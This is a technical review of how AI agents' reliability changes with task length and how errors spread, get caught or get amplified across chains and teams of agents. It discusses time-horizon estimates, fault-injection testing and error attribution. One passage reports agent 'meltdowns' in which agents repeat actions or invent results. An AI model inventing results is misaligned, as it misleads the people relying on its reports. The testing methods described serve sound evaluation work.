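Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A small change in a model's success rate could therefore move its horizon between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies in this range, as does the 23 minutes that Ord's model gives for 99% success.

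Long tasks raise a different problem, since there are few of them and METR often has to guess how long a human would take. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in March at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test was nearly saturated, meaning it had too few tasks hard enough to separate the best models. METR's November update added longer tasks.

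The human times depend on who did the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a horizon of 27 hours into 12 or 62. Such an error would barely affect the estimated speed of progress, since the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

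Horizons may also be much shorter in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Its figures imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, against a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure. But Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability, and it is about as long as the horizon that METR later measured for only 50% success. The table's 80% horizons of 4.1 to 8.7 hours are about 20 to 43 times OpenAI's figure. This comparison is rough because the models and months differ, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. Even so, a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long a task an agent can handle at work.

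### Reliability in different kinds of work

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) designed a benchmark to show how reliability changes with task length. It has 396 tasks, with 33 for each combination of four lengths and three kinds of work. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with a standard setup and three times with one that let them save notes, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The table gives results for the standard setup. The scores for each kind of work are the average share of a task completed, weighted by the importance of each part.

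| Human time | Tasks fully completed | Software score | Web research score | Document processing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The software score halved, while the document processing score hardly changed. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person just as long. A company that processes documents would therefore learn little from a time horizon measured on software tasks.

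Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster than the independent-step model predicts, but their example, Qwen3 30B, is not typical. It completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours were like four short tasks in a row, it should have completed 33% of these longer tasks (0.758^4), but it completed only 22.2%. When the calculation is repeated for all ten models, eight did better than predicted. Four is also a low choice, since the longer tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and a higher number would lower the predictions further.

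The other evidence is that agents on longer tasks more often failed before finishing even the first part. The model GLM-4.5 Air failed this early in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. An early mistake that the agent never corrects could cause this, but so could a harder first part. The benchmark can't distinguish these causes because its longer tasks are also different tasks.

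Khanal and colleagues also looked for *meltdowns*, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and begins to repeat actions, contradict what it saw earlier or invent results. The strongest models had the highest rates, up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to these models' more ambitious plans. The detector flags a sudden rise in the variety of tools used over the last five actions. It would miss a simple loop, because an agent that calls one tool five times in a row shows no variety, and it could flag a capable agent that has good reason to switch between tools. The 19% is therefore a rate of disorderly-looking tool use, and a person would need to read a sample of the flagged runs to estimate how many were real meltdowns.

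Saving notes didn't help any of the ten models on long tasks, and some did worse with them. In a trial run, models on free accounts used up their daily quotas after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. Running tasks of different lengths in random order would prevent this.

### A test for errors and recovery

To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, a tester can build short and long tasks from the same kind of step. For example, an agent could enter 10, 100 or 1,000 travel bookings in a ledger and keep a running total of the cost. The tester should draw the bookings for every length at random from one pool. As a check, the tester can give the last ten bookings of a long task to a fresh run as a short task. If the agent handles them better in the fresh run, length is the cause.

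The software then logs the ledger after each step, and a grader checks whether the agent handled the current booking correctly given the ledger it had, and whether the whole ledger is now correct. If the agent enters one price wrongly at step 30 and everything else correctly, it has made one error, but the total stays wrong until the agent repairs it. If it never does, a test that checked only the total would count 71 wrong steps out of 100.

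The tester can use the log to calculate the chance of a first error at each step by dividing the number of runs that first go wrong at that step by the number that had no errors before it. A roughly constant chance fits the independent-step model, while a rising one suggests that the length of the task itself causes errors.

Testing whether errors cause more errors requires an experiment, because runs that have already gone wrong may just contain harder bookings. The tester can pause 200 runs at step 20, put an error in one ledger entry in a random half of them, and let all 200 continue. Any difference in later errors between the two halves, beyond chance, must come from the planted error. Planting errors also reduces the number of runs needed to study recovery. An agent that errs once in 10,000 steps would make only about one mistake in a hundred 100-step runs, while planting provides a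 hundred mistakes at a known step.

For each planted error, the tester counts the steps until *detection*, when the agent first mentions or investigates the problem, and until *recovery*, when the ledger is correct again. An agent that detects errors quickly but can't repair them needs a way to undo its actions, while one that doesn't detect them needs more checks.

An estimate of the recovery rate must include runs in which the agent never recovers. Suppose an agent repairs 60 of 100 planted errors, after five steps on average, and leaves the other 40 in place for the remaining 80 steps. The 60 repaired runs alone give a 20% chance of recovery per step (1/5). Over all 100 runs, there were 60 recoveries in 3,500 steps spent in error (60 × 5 + 40 × 80), or 1.7% per step. If the agent makes an error in 1% of steps, the two-state model predicts that it will be in error 5% of the time at the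 20% recovery rate and 37% of the time at the 1.7% rate. Neither rate describes this agent well, because it repairs an error almost at once or not at all. The tester should report the share of errors repaired as well as the time taken to repair them.

The results also depend on which errors the tester plants. An agent will probably notice a flight in 1926 sooner than a flight on 4 March that should be on 3 April. It may treat a wrong price it entered earlier differently from one a tool just returned. The tester can compare how often the agent repairs planted errors with how often it repairs its own mistakes. If it repairs the planted ones much more often, they are too easy to spot.

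To predict results in real use, a developer also needs logs of real runs, which show how many steps ordinary tasks take and which actions nobody can undo. The developer can add this information to the two-state model, along with the measured rates of error and recovery, and compare the predicted failure rate with the actual rate in a random sample of finished work.

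## Tracing errors between agents and components

An agent reviewing its own work can often see how it reached each result. When several agents work together, one may pass the next a result without the steps that produced it. The next agent can correct an error in that result, repeat it or build on it. The same applies to any component whose output feeds another, such as a search engine or a transcription program.

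### Measuring a chain of agents

Three rates describe how a component handles its inputs. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong inputs it corrects, and the *pass-on rate* is the share it leaves wrong. The *new-error rate* is the share of correct inputs it turns into wrong outputs. For the whole chain, *amplification* is the final error rate divided by the first component's error rate.

For example, three agents might handle 10,000 trips. The first reads the travel dates from a customer's email, the second chooses a flight, and the third checks the details and pays.

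| Agent | Wrong inputs | Corrected | Passed on | New errors | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the dates | – | – | – | 500 (5%) | 500 |
| Chooses the flight | 500 | 200 (40%) | 300 | 190 (2% of 9,500) | 490 |
| Checks and pays | 490 | 147 (30%) | 343 | 95 (1% of 9,510) | 438 |

The final error rate is 4.4% and the amplification is 0.88 (438 ÷ 500), so the later agents remove slightly more errors than they add. If they corrected nothing, 783 trips would go wrong and the amplification would be 1.57.

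Amplification can be misleading when the first agent improves. If that agent misread only 1% of emails and nothing else changed, the final error rate would fall to 2.8%, but the amplification would rise to 2.8. A tester should therefore always report the final error rate as well.

Amplification above 1 also doesn't prove that one error causes others. In the version where the later agents correct nothing, the extra 283 failures are new mistakes on trips that had been correct until then. To detect a cascade, the tester has to compare how often an agent makes new mistakes when its inputs are wrong with how often it does so when they are right. If the second agent picks the wrong airport for 10% of trips with wrong dates but only 2% of trips with correct dates, wrong dates may be causing wrong airports.

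In larger teams, an error can reach several agents at once and return to the one that made it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this in the way epidemiologists model an infection. Suppose that each agent hears from *k* others. In each round of messages, an error crosses each link with probability β, and a share δ of the affected agents correct it. While few agents are affected, their number changes in each round by a factor of about:

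1 − δ + β*k*

The error spreads when β*k* is greater than δ, where *k* is the number of other agents each agent hears from. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.25, an error dies out when *k* is 2 (1 + β*k* − δ = 0.95) and grows when *k* is 4 (1.15). For teams with uneven connections, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links replaces *k*.

In the study's experiments, errors spread fastest in highly connected teams and in teams that sent everything through a central agent. The model's curves closely matched the observed growth in errors, but the researchers had fitted the curves to that growth, which is an easier test than predicting it.

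### Naming the failure

Testers need a shared set of labels to compare failures across systems. A common choice is MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025), who studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. It divides 14 kinds of failure into three groups: badly specified tasks or roles, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Agreement between labellers was high for judgements of this kind, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

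A high kappa shows that people apply the labels consistently, but some failures may still not fit any of them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three cases in which a team of agents had to estimate a probability. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. Both cases fit the taxonomy. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint, and no single label described this well.

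*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that the first mistake is often less of a problem than the team's failure to correct it. Agents received corrections, other answers or new evidence during discussion but didn't change their final answers. Giving the agents better evidence reduced failures, while changing the team's structure mostly changed which kinds of failure occurred.

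### Finding the agent at fault

To fix a failure, a developer needs to know which agent caused it and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would turn the failed run into a success. If a run contains several, they count only the earliest.

Researchers collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts identified the decisive error in each of 184 cases. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per case, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by judging one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error.

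| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These figures are averages over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task. The best method for finding the step where the error occurred barely beat random choice. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero for every method. Using OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek R1 instead of GPT-4o didn't consistently help.

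The results were more useful when combined across runs. In one hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. A developer could use a count of failures by agent to decide which agent to improve first.

GPT-4o and o1 are old models, so these percentages probably understate what current models can do. A newer benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also measures how often a method identifies the right agent and the right step, so developers can use it to test newer models.

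Some failures leave little evidence in the log. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that failed runs often finish without any error message, and that model graders given the same answers disagree about why a run failed.

Even a complete log can't establish a cause by itself. Suppose a log shows 100 trips on which the first agent passed on a wrong date, and 60 of them ended in a bad booking. The wrong date may not have caused all 60, because customers who write confusing emails may also ask for unusual routes, which the second agent often gets wrong anyway. If 25 of the 100 trips would have gone wrong even with the right date, the error caused a net increase of only 35 bad bookings. The log can't contain the figure of 25, because nobody ran those trips with the right date.

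The decisive-error labels in Zhang and colleagues' data have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues define an error as decisive if correcting it would make the run succeed, but their experts labeled the errors by reading the logs rather than by testing corrections.

### Fault injection

*Fault injection* means deliberately inserting an error into a system to see whether it is caught, contained or spread. The tester runs each task both with and without the error, which provides the comparison that a log lacks:

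1. Choose a component and a point where it hands over its work, such as the message in which the first agent gives the second the travel dates.
2. Write a realistic fault, if possible one that the component has made in real use. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, had a model change a name, relation, date or quantity in a text and leave the rest alone.
3. Run a task as far as the handover, then copy its whole state, including any files and databases.
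4. Insert the fault in one copy and leave the other unchanged. A third copy with a harmless rewording can show whether any edit at all would disturb the system.
5. Let all the copies continue with the same models, tools and settings. At each later component, record whether the error is still there and whether an agent questions or corrects it.
6. Repeat this for many tasks and compare the final failure rates.

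The copies are identical until the tester inserts the fault, so the task is equally hard in each. The models' outputs are still partly random, so a single pair is weak evidence. With enough pairs, this randomness averages out, and the remaining difference is the effect of the fault.

Suppose that a tester changes 3 April to 4 March in 200 tasks and gets these results:

| Outcome | Right date | Wrong date inserted |
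|---|---|---|
| Second agent uses 4 March | 0 | 150 |
| Third agent pays for 4 March | 0 | 90 |
| Booking is wrong for any reason | 14 | 98 |

The second agent passed on the error 75% of the time, and the third passed on 60% of the errors that reached it. The fault raised the failure rate by 42 percentage points, from 7% to 49%, with a 95% interval of roughly 34 to 50 points.

This method can measure the effect of very rare errors. If the first agent makes this mistake once in 10,000 trips, it causes an extra bad booking about once in 24,000 trips. Waiting for 25 such bookings would take about 600,000 trips, while the experiment took 400 runs. The tester still has to measure how often the first agent makes the mistake, but can test that agent alone. As with errors planted in a single agent's run, the result applies only to this kind of fault.

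### Predicting the whole from its parts

Testing every fault at every point in a large team of agents requires many runs, so Yu and colleagues developed REPA, which uses measurements of individual agents to predict how the whole team will respond to an error.

REPA uses matched runs to estimate how much a change in each agent's input alters its output, then combines these estimates along the connections between agents. In a simplified version, if one agent passes on half of a change and the next passes on 80% of what it receives, 40% of the original change reaches the end. If the same change also arrives by a second route, REPA adds the two effects. The full method tracks four kinds of error, including false facts and unsupported statements, and allows one kind to lead to another.

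The researchers tested REPA on ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten sets. Seven sets cover subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and three require combining facts from several documents. REPA's ranking of the conditions by how far errors spread had an average correlation of 0.81 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. But its predictions of the size of the effect were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

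| Subject | Rank correlation | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Photosynthesis | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.81 | 0.29 |

A developer could use REPA to decide which part of a system to test first, but not to estimate how often the system will fail. Its scores measure how much the final text changes, and a large change doesn't always make an answer wrong. Another weakness is that in the prediction experiments, the model that scored the changes received information about the inserted error, although it was told not to treat that information as evidence.

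Matched runs can also help find a faulty agent. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a team, a version of REPA identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agents whose output had changed. But the disabled agent produced only a placeholder, which is a much more obvious fault than a wrong date.

### Chains that reduce errors

Later agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains on ten subjects. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. Each agent received the original request and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1.

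In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, an amplification of 0.64. In chains of two, the amplification was 0.84. The team also traced individual claims from one agent to the next and classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened and 7% as worse.

However, factual accuracy fell slightly in the chains of three, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Amplification calculated from inaccuracy instead of the hallucination score is about 1.1 (23.1 ÷ 21.1), which means errors grew by about a tenth. The two measures may differ partly because later agents sometimes deleted claims or "corrected" true ones. An answer with fewer specific claims is less likely to contain a hallucination, but it can also leave out correct information.

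Another problem is that the improvement could come partly from LLaMA-3-70B's lower tendency to hallucinate, rather than from having a chain. The averages by model exactly match the averages by position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer in these runs and LLaMA always wrote the third.

A separate test that varied the order of the models helps to distinguish the two. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it answered last of the three. Seeing earlier answers therefore seems to have reduced its score by about a fifth, compared with the fall of more than a third in the main result. Jamshidi and colleagues got the lowest final score, 0.263, when GPT-5.3 answered first, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and then LLaMA.

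### Team structure

If several agents each do one part of a task, a coordinator can check their work before combining it. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for the benefit. With *n* agents that each make an error with probability *p*, and a coordinator that catches a share *d* of errors, the chance that at least one error survives is:

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*

If four agents each err 5% of the time and nobody checks their work, they produce a flawed result 18.5% of the time. This falls to 4.9% if a coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors. These figures assume that the agents' errors are independent and that the coordinator adds none of its own.

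The largest of these studies to compare structures on real tasks is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. It covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate until they reach agreement. These are the average shares of tasks completed on five of the six benchmarks:

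| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

In financial analysis, a centralised team failed 43% less often than a single agent. The work is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Planning in Minecraft involves short sequences of steps, each dependent on the last, and dividing them up added work without any benefit. On the sixth benchmark, which uses a computer's command line, independent teams did about as well as a single agent and centralised teams did worse.

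Spreading errors only partly explain the teams' failures. Kim and colleagues gave every structure the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less computing to reason with than an agent working alone. A company willing to pay for more computing might get better results from a team. Extra agents also tended to help less when a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the tasks, which today's stronger models will do more often.

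Checking reduced some kinds of error. Agents in independent teams left out necessary information in 24.1% of cases and contradicted themselves in 16.8%. In centralised teams, the rates were 8.3% and 9.1%. Hybrid teams, which had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents, had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for teams with only a coordinator.

The study's best-known figures are that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed 53% of the tasks and no team can fail more than 100%. Kim and colleagues put amplification in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates they report imply 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98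 and 1.03 for the other structures. On average, teams that checked their work failed about as often as single agents, but they did much better on some tasks and much worse on others.

### Failures that agents share

Many systems send the same question to several models and take the majority answer. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on the same question only about 0.7% of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). If they always fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single model.

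Even a small overlap in errors makes a majority vote less reliable. Suppose three models each get 5% of questions wrong. If a fifth of those errors come from questions that mislead all three models, and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 1.5% of the time. That is about twice the rate if all their errors were independent.

A tester can measure how much two models' failures overlap by giving them the same inputs and counting how often both fail. If each fails on 500 of 10,000 inputs, chance would produce about 25 shared failures. If there are 200, the second model fails on 40% of the inputs the first fails on, instead of 5%, which makes it a poor backup. For questions with many possible answers, the tester should also record whether the wrong answers match, because identical wrong answers look like confirmation instead of revealing a disagreement.

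Different models sometimes fail on the same prompt, as 15 of 18 did on a spatial reasoning prompt in Humanity's First Exam. That example doesn't show whether the 15 models gave the same wrong answer, or how often models share mistakes in ordinary use.

Mixing models doesn't reliably solve this problem. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger model in each team. The results show that a weaker model can lower a team's score despite bringing a different perspective, but the study measured success rather than shared errors.

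Agents can also fail together because they rely on the same source. Yu and colleagues inserted false facts into either the information all the agents shared or one agent's input. Across six team structures, a fault in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while a fault in the shared information lowered it by 16 to 27 points. In one team where the agents exchanged messages freely, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

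A test that inserts faults into one agent at a time would therefore make these teams look much safer than they are. If a booking system's agents all read the same timetable, the tester should also put an error in the timetable and check whether any agent consults another source before paying.
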